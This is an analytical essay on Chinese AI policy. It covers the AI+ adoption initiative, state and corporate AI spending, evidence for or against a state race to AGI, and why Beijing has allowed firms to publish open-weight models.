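Manufacturing is the easiest field in which to trace the initiative from the State Council down to the agencies. The State Council called in general terms for AI at every stage of industry, from design to operation. Four months later, eight agencies turned this into a programme, MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026).

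By 2027, the agencies want three to five general-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing, 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets, 500 typical applications and 1,000 benchmark firms for others to copy. Officials can count all of these, which makes them better targets than the 70% figure, whose base is unspecified. But a ministry that needs 1,000 agents will probably find enough to meet the target, and the count doesn't show whether anyone uses them.

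Most of the programme's instruments rely on money from other bodies. The agencies plan to coordinate existing funding channels and draw on a national AI investment fund. They encourage central state-owned firms to go first and open their operations to AI suppliers, which gives those suppliers large customers. They also encourage local governments to issue "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which are credits that reduce a firm's costs for renting computing power or using a model.

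Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization responded in July 2026 with a notice that cites the agencies' programme in its first line. The commission offers to cover up to 40 million yuan (about $6 million) of the cost of renting computing power to develop or apply industrial models and agents. The supplier must be an unrelated company, presumably so that firms can't collect the subsidy by renting from themselves. A manufacturer that uses someone else's large model can receive up to 5 million yuan, and up to 5 million more for buying training data. A base for testing AI in manufacturing can receive up to 20 million. The commission also wants cloud platforms to give factories free trials and vouchers for tokens, the units of text that suppliers charge for when a model is used.

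Within a year of the State Council's August Opinions, Shanghai factories could claim money from the city for using AI. The city would probably have subsidised industrial AI without the Opinions, though perhaps less generously. On 11 August 2025, ten days before the date on the State Council's text, Shanghai's authorities had issued their own "AI+manufacturing" plan, which aimed to get 3,000 manufacturers using AI within three years. In April 2026, seven Shanghai departments offered firms compute and model vouchers in a separate plan for industrial internet platforms.

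Other provinces have made their own AI plans. Guangdong plans to channel more than 20 billion yuan into AI by 2027, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong's AI manufacturing plan targets over 20 billion yuan investment by 2027* (2025). Shandong wants its AI industry to take in more than 250 billion yuan by 2028, over a tenth of the national total, according to Huanqiu's *山东发布“人工智能+制造”行动方案* (2026). Chongqing has set the same 250 billion yuan target for 2030. If every province aims for an outsized share of the same market, some will build capacity that nobody needs. The eight agencies seem to have anticipated this, because they warned against "rat race" competition.

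### AI+ in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, gave the initiative firmer backing. Its outline calls for full implementation of AI+, according to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026). The draft submitted to the legislature combined adoption with more ambitious research. It encouraged work on AI agents and embodied AI and proposed to explore paths to AGI, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

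Shortly before the plan was adopted, Arcesati wrote in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that she expected AI to feature throughout it. She wrote that China's leaders see AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology and hope it will help with everything from an ageing population to climate change. She reads the 70% and 90% figures as signals to cadres and firms about where to direct their efforts. She sees self-reliance, especially in chips, as the other major theme, so the state would be building up domestic suppliers while creating customers for them.

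The NDRC's public case for the initiative is mostly economic. At a news conference in November 2026, its officials said they would spread AI across industries to create new drivers of growth, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reported that the commission's Wang Ruomeng gave priority to mining, work at height and disaster response. Few people would protest if machines took over these dangerous jobs. China also has more than 30 national pilot bases, where firms can test an application before paying to install it.

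### How much adoption has there been?

The NDRC says that the overall penetration rate of AI in "key industries" has passed 80%, according to Xinhua. This does not show that China met its 70% target a year early, because the target concerns devices and agents. The industry ministry also has a much lower figure for factories. One of its officials said in December 2026 that just over 30% of manufacturers above a certain size had adopted AI, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Manufacturing is surely a key industry, so the two agencies are almost certainly counting different things. The NDRC may be counting any sector or large company that uses some AI somewhere in its operations. The ministry's figure is the better guide to ordinary factories, although a manufacturer might qualify with a single camera that checks for defects.

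The target does cover devices, and the same official reported that more than 100 million, including AI phones and computers, shipped in the first half of 2026. Even if all of them stayed in China, that is about one for every eleven of the country's internet users. Earlier shipments add to the total, but 70% by the end of 2027 still looks hard to reach unless officials define "smart device" broadly.

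The only regular series is a count of individuals who use generative AI, published by the China Internet Network Information Center, a state body. Newsgd's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* gives the figure for June 2025, just before the Opinions were issued, and Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) gives the one for that December. The Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *Çin yapay zekada hız kesmiyor* relays the mid-2026 count from China Daily.

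| Date | Users of generative AI | Share of population | Added in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 million | about 18% | |
| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% | 266 million |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% | 87 million |
| June 2026 | over 700 million | over 50% | about 100 million |

More than half the population now uses generative AI, but the surge came in the first half of 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model and before the State Council published its AI+ policy. Growth since then has been less than half as fast, though still fast by most standards. It is hard to see an effect of AI+ in these numbers, though they don't measure what it has done for factories. Most of the use is also fairly light. Nearly half of users process pictures or video with it, and about a third use it for work summaries, meeting notes or slides.

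There is much less independent measurement. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 31.3% of working-age Americans used AI in the first quarter of 2026. China seems to be ahead when its figures are compared with this estimate. But Microsoft and the Chinese centre count different populations and may count different things as use, so the comparison only weakly supports the claim that China leads in spreading AI. On depth of use, Sheehan cites the ChinAI newsletter, which looked at how state firms and local governments had taken up DeepSeek's model in the months after its release and called the adoption "shallow, narrow, and slow". That was in 2025, before the AI+ Opinions, and repeating the same check now would be very useful.

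### Will it work?

Scott Singer, a colleague of Sheehan's at the Carnegie Endowment, argued within a week of the plan's publication that it would fall well short. He compared it with Internet+, the 2015 campaign that AI+ is named after. In the mid-2010s, Beijing signalled its priorities and private investors supplied much of the money. By Singer's figures, China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. But in early 2025, venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half from a year earlier, and indebted local governments couldn't make up the difference.

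Singer thinks the shortage is worse for AI because the work takes longer. Mobile payments and food delivery already worked when investors arrived, so investors only had to fund attracting users and building logistics. Adapting a language model to a hospital's procedures, its existing systems and the law takes months or years of development. He expects that, without investors prepared to wait, most AI+ projects will stall before they solve these problems.

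Sheehan gives similar reasons why the initiative could fail, with more emphasis on investors' lost trust in the government. Many private investors lost money because of erratic policy between 2018 and 2023 and are reluctant to follow the government into another favoured industry. Government revenue also fell from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, partly because local governments earn less from selling land. Some local governments had stopped paying their employees and contractors.

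But Sheehan also gives reasons the plan might succeed. The places that matter most for AI, such as Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing, are less short of money than the rest. Investors may have been waiting for this kind of signal. China's robotics start-ups are close to its factories, so engineers can quickly test their work and fix what fails. The plan might also persuade judges to let AI companies train on copyrighted work more freely, which would cost the state almost nothing. The United States Studies Centre adds a precedent, Made in China 2025, which helped electric vehicles and high-speed rail a lot, but aircraft and chips less.

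Sheehan thinks the initiative is more likely to fail than succeed. He expects plans like this to have most of their effect within about two years, and he thinks the usual means of carrying them out lack resources. If China spreads AI successfully over the next five to ten years, he would credit a general economic recovery, cheaper technology or the persistence of Chinese entrepreneurs.

Fifteen months of results don't refute either account, but they fit Sheehan's better. Huge numbers of ordinary people took up AI, mostly because a good free model appeared. Rich places like Shanghai and Guangdong offer the largest sums, as his case for success would predict. Inland Chongqing has vouchers too, but its plan mentions seeking support from a national voucher scheme. Even Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper with an incentive to report success, lists high deployment costs and fragmented applications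 among the obstacles to wider use.

Singer's headline, which ends "It Won't Work", now looks too strong if "work" means getting people and large firms to use AI at all. But his argument is about rebuilding workflows, which the official counts barely measure. Arcesati suggests that a better test is whether output per worker rises in each industry. The adoption figures above don't measure that, and if Ding is right about general-purpose technologies, even a successful programme might not pass this test for years.

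### How far AI+ reveals a belief

A government with the infrastructure view would almost have to write something like AI+, with its adoption targets and its subsidies for users.

A government with the decisive view could also have good reasons to write the AI+ plan. Paying customers would give Chinese labs revenue for training larger models. Factories and hospitals would produce data that no one can scrape from the internet, and the industry ministry has said it wants to use that data. Its 2026 "model-data resonance" drive is meant to create a loop where models improve industrial work and the resulting data improves the models, according to Huanqiu's *推动“人工智能+制造”走深走实*. Adoption also gives domestic chipmakers a market while their products are still behind Nvidia's. The eight agencies ask for both better training chips and smarter steel mills in the same programme.

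The two governments should differ most in how they use scarce resources. Shanghai is giving factories vouchers to rent computing power, which is scarce in China. A government that thought the next training run might decide the balance of power would want those chips used for training, not for inspecting car parts. But the factories may be renting older or weaker chips that frontier labs don't want, in which case the subsidy takes little away from the labs. We don't know which chips the vouchers pay for, so we can't treat the subsidy as strong evidence of what Beijing believes.

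AI+ also takes up officials' attention, which is scarce. Sheehan expected it to be the Party's largest effort to mobilise money, chips, talent and bureaucratic energy for AI in the coming years, and he takes its focus on applications as a likely sign of what the leadership wants most. He says he can't rule out the suspicion, which he attributes to Julian Gewirtz among others, that the public emphasis on applications could be a smokescreen for work on AGI. But thousands of officials have spent more than a year on AI+, which would be a lot of effort for a smokescreen.

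AI+ is modest evidence for the infrastructure view. If a government with that view was nearly certain to adopt such a plan, and one with the decisive view was perhaps half as likely to, the likelihood ratio of the decisive view to the infrastructure view is about one half. The ratio would be lower, favouring the infrastructure view more strongly, if Beijing had made the adoption targets binding or had clearly diverted its best chips to meet them.

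## Is Beijing funding a race to AGI?

The Chinese state is investing heavily in AI, but outsiders have found no sign that it is gathering money, chips and researchers into one project to reach AGI first. Most of the state funds that analysts cite pay for chip factories, data centres or start-ups in many fields. Private companies supply most of the money for the largest AI computing projects, and they spend far less than their American rivals.

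### What the state has put up

The table lists the main public commitments. The dollar figures use the November 2026 rate of 6.705 yuan to the dollar given in Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings*.

| Fund or programme | Amount | Period | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third national semiconductor fund ("Big Fund III") | 344 billion yuan ($51 billion) | 15 years from May 2024 | Chip factories, equipment and materials | Mostly state capital, committed |
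| National AI Industry Investment Fund | About 60 billion yuan ($9 billion) | From January 2025 | Stakes in AI companies | State-backed, committed |
| National venture capital guidance fund | About 1 trillion yuan ($149 billion) | 20 years from 2025 | Start-ups in AI, quantum technology, hydrogen and other fields | Announced target, public and private money |
| Shanghai's municipal AI fund | About 22.5 billion yuan ($3.4 billion) | From 2024 | AI companies, often through other funds | City money, committed |
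| "East Data, West Computing" network | Over 43.5 billion yuan ($6.5 billion) | 2022 to mid-2024 | Data-centre hubs in eight regions | Direct investment, reported as spent |

Adding these sums together counts some money twice, because Big Fund III is one of the founding investors in the national AI fund. The venture fund's trillion yuan is what the government hopes to raise, largely from local governments and private investors, and it comes to only 50 billion yuan a year across all the fund's fields. Even if we ignore all this and count every yuan as AI spending, the total is about $220 billion, less than a third of what four American companies expect to spend in 2026 alone.

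The table also leaves out much state help, such as cheap land and power, the state telecoms companies' data centres, and bank credit. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan of financing for AI companies and their suppliers over five years. Most such financing has to be repaid, so it isn't comparable with a grant, but it makes AI cheaper to build.

The purpose of the spending is more revealing than the amount. The computing network moves data centres to western provinces, where land and electricity cost less. Beijing launched it in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and split it among eight regions. The chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, so a government preparing a single large run would want the chips close together. A dispersed network suits many customers running smaller jobs, which is what a government that held the infrastructure view would build for.

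### Cities and their laboratories

Local AGI programmes, such as Anhui's three-year plan for 2023 to 2025, are weak evidence of what the central leadership wants, because local officials have their own reasons for backing AI. Asia Society reports that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, growth in businesses and the tax base, innovation, and social stability. An official can do well on all four by building an AI park where no one trains a frontier model.

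China's two richest cities, Beijing and Shanghai, also support research laboratories. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence dates from 2018, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing institute for general AI both date from 2020. Few figures for their budgets are public. All three are serious research centres, and the Beijing Academy was briefly a leader in building very large models. In 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, more than any other model known at the time.

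Beijing therefore had an academy that could have led a national project a year and a half before ChatGPT. If the leadership had wanted such a project, it could have given the academy the country's best chips and engineers. Instead, private companies overtook the academy, and the strongest Chinese models now come from firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

The state also doesn't seem to be gathering researchers in one place. Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026) says that DeepSeek first sought outside money so that it could offer shares to its employees, whom rivals were poaching. One of those who left, Luo Fuli, went to lead the model team at Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars. If the government were running a single push to the frontier, it would presumably not let a phone company hire researchers away from its best laboratory.

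### The state's stake in DeepSeek

The best evidence that Beijing is paying for AGI is its investment in DeepSeek through the national AI fund. The company took outside money for the first time in mid-2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that he put basic research and AGI ahead of short-term profit, so the fund knew his priorities when it invested.

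The fund also got better terms than any other investor. The others had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, without voting rights, and could not sell for five years. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* reports that only the state fund invested in the company directly, kept its voting rights and was exempt from the lock-up. The account comes from Reuters, which could not verify the details.

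The state's share of the money was probably modest. Liang reportedly put in about 20 billion yuan, while Tencent was considering 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. If all three invested those amounts, roughly 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) was left for the state fund and everyone else. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang kept control.

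DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more in October 2026. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* describes the investors as leading names in Chinese technology and some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. DeepSeek is therefore no longer self-funded, as it was in early 2025, and the state has now chosen to fund its ambitions, at least in part.

The DeepSeek stake is slight evidence for the decisive view. A state fund set up to invest in AI would want a stake in China's most famous AI company whatever the fund's managers believed about AGI, and voting rights would help it monitor the company. Asia Society also reports that central and local governments are seeking shares in start-ups across the industry, and that firms with plans abroad often resist because state ownership can put off foreign customers. This wider push for shares makes the DeepSeek stake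 look less like a special project.

### What the companies spend

Capital expenditure (capex) is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. All the sums in the next table are company money, but some are much firmer than others.

| Company | Capex for 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Company's forecast |
| Google | $195–205 billion | Company's forecast |
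| Microsoft | $170 billion | Company's forecast |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Company's forecast |
| ByteDance | $30–70 billion | Plans described by unnamed sources |
| Tencent | About 248 billion yuan ($37 billion) | 166 billion yuan spent by September, plus an estimate |
| Alibaba | About 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) | September quarter multiplied by four |

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts the four American companies' total spending at $720–740 billion, of which they had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, also expects more than $720 billion, nearly three times the total two years earlier.

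Tencent's figure is the most reliable Chinese one. The company spent 84.7 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 and 81.4 billion in the third quarter, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* reports that Tencent's managers expect to spend about the same in the fourth quarter as in the third, and the full-year estimate uses that forecast. Alibaba's figure is rougher and probably too high, because its spending had been rising. It spent 50.48 billion yuan in the September quarter, 60% more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*.

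ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is the biggest uncertainty. In May 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) cited sources saying the company had raised its planned capital spending by at least a quarter. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* puts the new figure at more than 200 billion yuan. Later, The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion*, whose headline is in Singapore dollars, cited people familiar with the company's discussions who gave a preliminary figure of as much as US$70 billion. ByteDance spent about US$25 billion in 2025, so US$70 billion would nearly triple its spending in a year.

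On these figures, the four American companies will spend five to eight times as much as the three Chinese ones. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because data centres cost less to build in China. But Fitzgerald quotes Google as saying that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment. If the Chinese companies divide their spending similarly, lower construction costs affect only about a third of it.

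Lack of enthusiasm is not what is holding the Chinese companies back. Relative to its size, Tencent is spending about as much on AI infrastructure as Google. Each put roughly 40% of its quarterly revenue into it, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. Both spent more cash than they took in.

Still, Alibaba and Tencent are behaving like companies with shareholders. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November that he might lower both its capital spending and its target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, and that he expected cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028, according to HK01's *阿里ADR早段升3.6% 季度資本性支出飆六成 管理層擬降支出目標*. Tencent expects its spending to decline from 2028. If Beijing thought these companies were in a race that would decide the balance of power, it would have good reason to cover their losses so that they didn't have to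 slow down. There is no sign so far that it has offered to do this.

Capex is also a poor measure of effort towards AGI. Much of the equipment is for customers who want to run existing models, and some of it has nothing to do with AI. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence in what Amazon or Google told investors that quarter. The gap shows that American companies are building far more computing capacity than Chinese ones, but not how much of its capacity either side devotes to frontier AI.

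### Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument and the replies

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in their 2025 essay for The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, that there had been "no signs of a major investment in a Manhattan-type Project for AGI". The original Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945, employed over 100,000 people under military command. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that Beijing was instead helping both large and small firms get computing power and data. They also point to the private sector promotion law of April 2025, which promised businesses stronger protection and suggested that the state meant to reduce its control over them. Beijing would be unlikely to pass such a law if it were about to take over the AI industry.

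Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-authored the research behind Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which describes how American technology companies used talk of a Chinese race to win benefits including military partnerships and lighter regulation. Those benefits give the companies a motive to exaggerate, but the claim about a Manhattan-type project has to be judged on evidence from China. That evidence has changed since he and Loke wrote, because Chinese companies' spending has surged and the state has bought into DeepSeek.

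China's chip funds are close to worthless as evidence of whether Beijing is racing to AGI, because a government would want chips for cars, phones and missiles even if it had no interest in AGI. Big Fund III could be the first stage of an AGI programme, and a sensible one, since China is short of the advanced chips that frontier training needs. But China set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and its second in 2019, well before a race to AGI was widely discussed. The third fund is about two-thirds larger than the second, and the American export controls of 2022 are enough to explain the increase.

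A more serious objection is that private laboratories may be pursuing AGI without a state project. The United States has no Manhattan Project for AGI either, and its companies lead the world. A Chinese leader who believed AGI would be decisive might reasonably conclude that Liang and ByteDance would reach it faster than a ministry, then give them money and leave them alone. State investment in DeepSeek fits this account quite well.

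This explanation would be easier to believe if the state were giving its leading companies whatever they needed most.

Feng reports that ByteDance is buying a larger share of its chips from domestic suppliers, partly because Beijing wants it to, although those chips are weaker than Nvidia's. Asia Society says Chinese labs mostly define AGI as a system smart enough to do human work, and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Letting these labs pursue that goal does not by itself mean that Beijing is backing a race to AGI.

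The remaining possibility is that Beijing is funding a race to AGI in secret. If so, it would most likely hide the spending in the military budget, which China publishes only in outline.

### What the military buys

Chinese military units publish many of their unclassified tenders and contract awards, and researchers at CSET have twice reviewed them in bulk. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined some 340 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. The armed forces were buying practical things, such as autonomous vehicles, software to predict equipment failures, and tools for analysing intelligence and recognising targets. CSET estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That figure is surely too low for today, but Tencent now spends more than seven times as much on capital expenditure in a single quarter.

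CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) covers nearly 2,900 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. More than 1,500 organisations won at least one, an average of fewer than two each. State defence companies and research institutes were prominent suppliers, but so were universities and small private firms.

China's public military contracts show each unit seeking AI to help with its own job, as units do when a military buys a general-purpose technology. The contracts don't rule out a secret central AGI programme, because nobody would advertise one in a public tender. They are better evidence about the ordinary military, which seems to want AI for particular uses and to be content to buy it from many suppliers.

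### Could a large programme stay hidden?

Most Americans learned of the Manhattan Project only when the first bomb fell on Japan, so a lack of public evidence doesn't rule out a secret Chinese AGI project. But specialists could see signs of the Manhattan Project earlier. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that he thought they were working on a bomb. Chinese AI researchers, by contrast, are still publishing and still move between competing companies.

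Whether outsiders would notice the computers depends on the size of the project. A training run of 2×10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest known Chinese ones, would take roughly 6,500 Nvidia H100 chips three months, running at 40% of their theoretical speed. That many chips would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre, which would not look unusual in a satellite photograph. A run ten times larger would need about 65,000 chips to finish in the same time, and about 90 megawatts of power. Overtaking the American labs would probably take more than that, plus a great deal of computing for experiments.

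A project on that scale would be hard to hide in China now. Advanced chips are scarce, so companies would notice if the state took theirs. Asia Society reports that Chinese labs still do most of their frontier training on Nvidia's Blackwell-class hardware, which they access through partners abroad. A secret state programme could hardly rent its computers in foreign data centres, especially now that Washington has announced new limits on remote access to them.

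The absence of a visible programme is good evidence against a very large one and weak evidence against a small one. If a government with the decisive view had an even chance of starting a project large enough to notice, and outsiders would notice it four times in five, they would see nothing 60% of the time. A government with the infrastructure view would almost never start one, so outsiders would see nothing nearly every time. The likelihood ratio of the decisive view to the infrastructure view is therefore about 0.6, which modestly favours the infrastructure view. If a government with the decisive view would more likely have relied on private labs or a small secret team, the ratio moves closer to one.

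## Why has Beijing let Chinese firms give away their best models?

Chinese firms had commercial reasons to publish their models, and the government expected to benefit too. Up to the summer of 2026, officials apparently saw no danger serious enough to stop the firms. The models also trailed the best American ones, so publishing them gave the United States little it didn't already have.

A firm's decision to publish a model shows what its managers want. The state's permission reveals something about Beijing only if officials knew what they were allowing, and its active support reveals more if the state gives something up to provide it.

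### From R1 to Kimi K3

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. Other labs soon did the same. Alibaba published most of its Qwen family. In November 2025 Moonshot published Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though still behind the leading American ones. DeepSeek V4 followed in April 2026, and in June Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, published GLM-5.2.

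Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular leaderboard for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). No Chinese model had done that before, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 also finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on a broader ranking of text models, and cost 40% less. Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July.

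Some of the best Chinese models stayed closed. ByteDance has not published the weights of its Doubao models. Alibaba sold Qwen 3 Max and the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, which lets customers send requests to a model without having its weights. It went back to publishing the weights of its top model with Qwen 3.8. If Beijing had been ordering firms to publish, ByteDance and Alibaba presumably could not have kept these models closed.

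"Give away" is also not quite accurate, because Moonshot and Alibaba now both want a share of the revenue when other companies host their newest models for paying customers. Moonshot released K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

### What the firms gain

Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but its leaders changed their minds after seeing how famous R1 had made DeepSeek. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, described the new plan in an interview: "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it" (quoted in Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Jamestown Foundation). He also said that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market at all, because "people just don't accept your API". Customers who run an open model on their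 own machines don't have to send their data to China.

The fame from publishing a model helps start-ups attract investors and engineers. Publishing also helps labs cope with the shortage of chips, as Graham Webster of Stanford University points out. A lab with too few chips can't easily serve many users and train its next model at the same time. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve the users with their own chips.

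Giving models away makes less sense for Alibaba, which runs a huge cloud business and wants customers to rent its servers. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's technical staff wanted to publish everything, while its managers gave more weight to API revenue. Chinese lab leaders told Asia Society that Alibaba's closed releases were a business decision. They also said that Chinese customers pay little for text models, so the labs increasingly depend on customers abroad, with whom a reputation for openness helps most.

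### What the state gains

Publishing models spreads them through the Chinese economy and lets developers everywhere improve them at no cost to the state. Cheung and Wang think this partly makes up for China's shortage of computing power. Publishing also helps Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their chips and software to run a model well once they have its weights. This matters because Nvidia's main defence against competitors is the software developers already use with its chips. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told investors in May 2026 that this defence was breaking down quickly, though it still took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

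Another motive is security. A ministry, bank or army unit that has the weights can run a model offline, train it further on classified data and keep using it even if the supplier cuts off access. But security explains less than Cheung and Wang suggest, because Beijing could have told firms to give their weights to government users without releasing them publicly.

Influence abroad is a better explanation for letting the whole world have the models. Kendra Schaefer told DigiChina that their popularity offered a once-in-a-generation chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, particularly while the United States had no cheap, open alternative. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, hopes that countries that adopt the models will also accept Chinese technical standards. He calls this 以技术带规则, "using technology to carry rules". Washington can do little to stop models from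 spreading this way. The Biden administration's last export rule for AI covered closed weights but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule.

Cheap Chinese models also put pressure on American firms' prices. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek report, describes a test in which seven models built the same online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully. Building the site cost $11.91 with Kimi K3, $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max and $48.99 with Fable 5. But it cost only $4.35 with OpenAI's budget model, so American firms can compete on price when they want to. In Axios's *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says American labs are "clearly worried". He infers this from their chief executives'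 lobbying against open weights. Webster thinks Beijing might welcome this pressure as an answer to American chip controls, but he doesn't cite any official who has said so.

### Words, money and a new organisation

Chinese officials were praising openness before these models existed. The phrase Xi used in Shanghai in July 2026, "open source and openness", comes from the 2017 AI plan, whose drafters were thinking of open-source development in general. It now also covers open weights.

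Much of the government's more recent language is about poorer countries. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for helping them close the gap in AI, and the AI+ Opinions repeated this in 2025. In July 2026 the NDRC added an eight-point plan for international cooperation on AI. It also made the sharing of open-source AI conditional on systems for checking compliance, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Meanwhile, China's standards body began drafting rules on how firms release open models and how others reuse them.

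Material support from the state is harder to connect with openness. Local governments give AI firms office space, some computing power and access to senior officials, but that is ordinary industrial policy. The state bought into DeepSeek about a year and a half after R1, so that investment can't have funded the model's release. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government support played a substantial role in the success of Chinese open models but wasn't the only cause, and they warn that this support may not last.

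The most concrete support is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It will have its headquarters in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China, and the UN secretary-general attended. The reported members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. The next day Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, as well as cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

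Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also set up to serve developing countries before anyone else did. The bank offered loans, while WAICO mainly offers access to models, most of which its members could already download. Homeland Security Newswire warns that an institution able to spread a resource can also ration it. WAICO could ration future models, training and computing power, but nobody can take back weights that are already public. Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found bodies for governing technology have not been particularly successful, and she wants to see a broader range of members before she believes in WAICO.

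WAICO fits the infrastructure view well, but it also takes few resources. Providing a thousand training places a year would not interfere with a race to AGI.

### Who builds on Chinese weights

Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads in 2025. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, which gives Qwen the largest family of models there.

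Some of the countries using Chinese models are wary of China. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model, with some funding from a government programme. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. The same programme funded a model that the Japanese lab Abeja built on Qwen. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, also uses Qwen.

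American companies also use Chinese models. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase run them on local servers, according to El Financiero. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from MiniMax in Shanghai. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem. When officials in Washington talked of restrictions, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad limits on open models, according to Lawfare.

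All this gives China influence, but not much control. Rakuten's copy of DeepSeek V3 will keep working whatever Beijing decides. Rakuten depends on China only for the next version, and it could switch if another country published a better model.

### Webster's inference

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that the Chinese government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 by legal or other means. Since it didn't, officials must not have thought that the releases carried an unacceptable risk.

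Chinese leaders could fear that dissidents would use the models against the Party, but Webster thinks this is unlikely to prompt a ban on releasing them. Anyone trying to reach many Chinese people online faces identity checks and surveillance, and running the largest models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He takes cyberattacks more seriously, because a disaster traced to a Chinese model could damage China's systems and its reputation. Still, Chinese systems were already vulnerable, and an attacker needs expertise and computing power as well as a model. Evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon might also alarm the leadership, but officials could respond by requiring developers to keep dangerous information out of the training data.

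Several Chinese experts gave Webster another reason for calm, which is that American labs are ahead and will probably run into the worst surprises first. Beijing can watch what happens and block a release later if it needs to.

His inference is weak for R1, because Chinese officials can hardly have weighed its risks carefully in advance. Many of them probably first learned from R1 how close their own labs were to the frontier. The inference is much stronger for Kimi K3. By then the commerce ministry had already called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Moonshot also announced the release date for the weights in advance, so officials had eleven days after the launch to step in.

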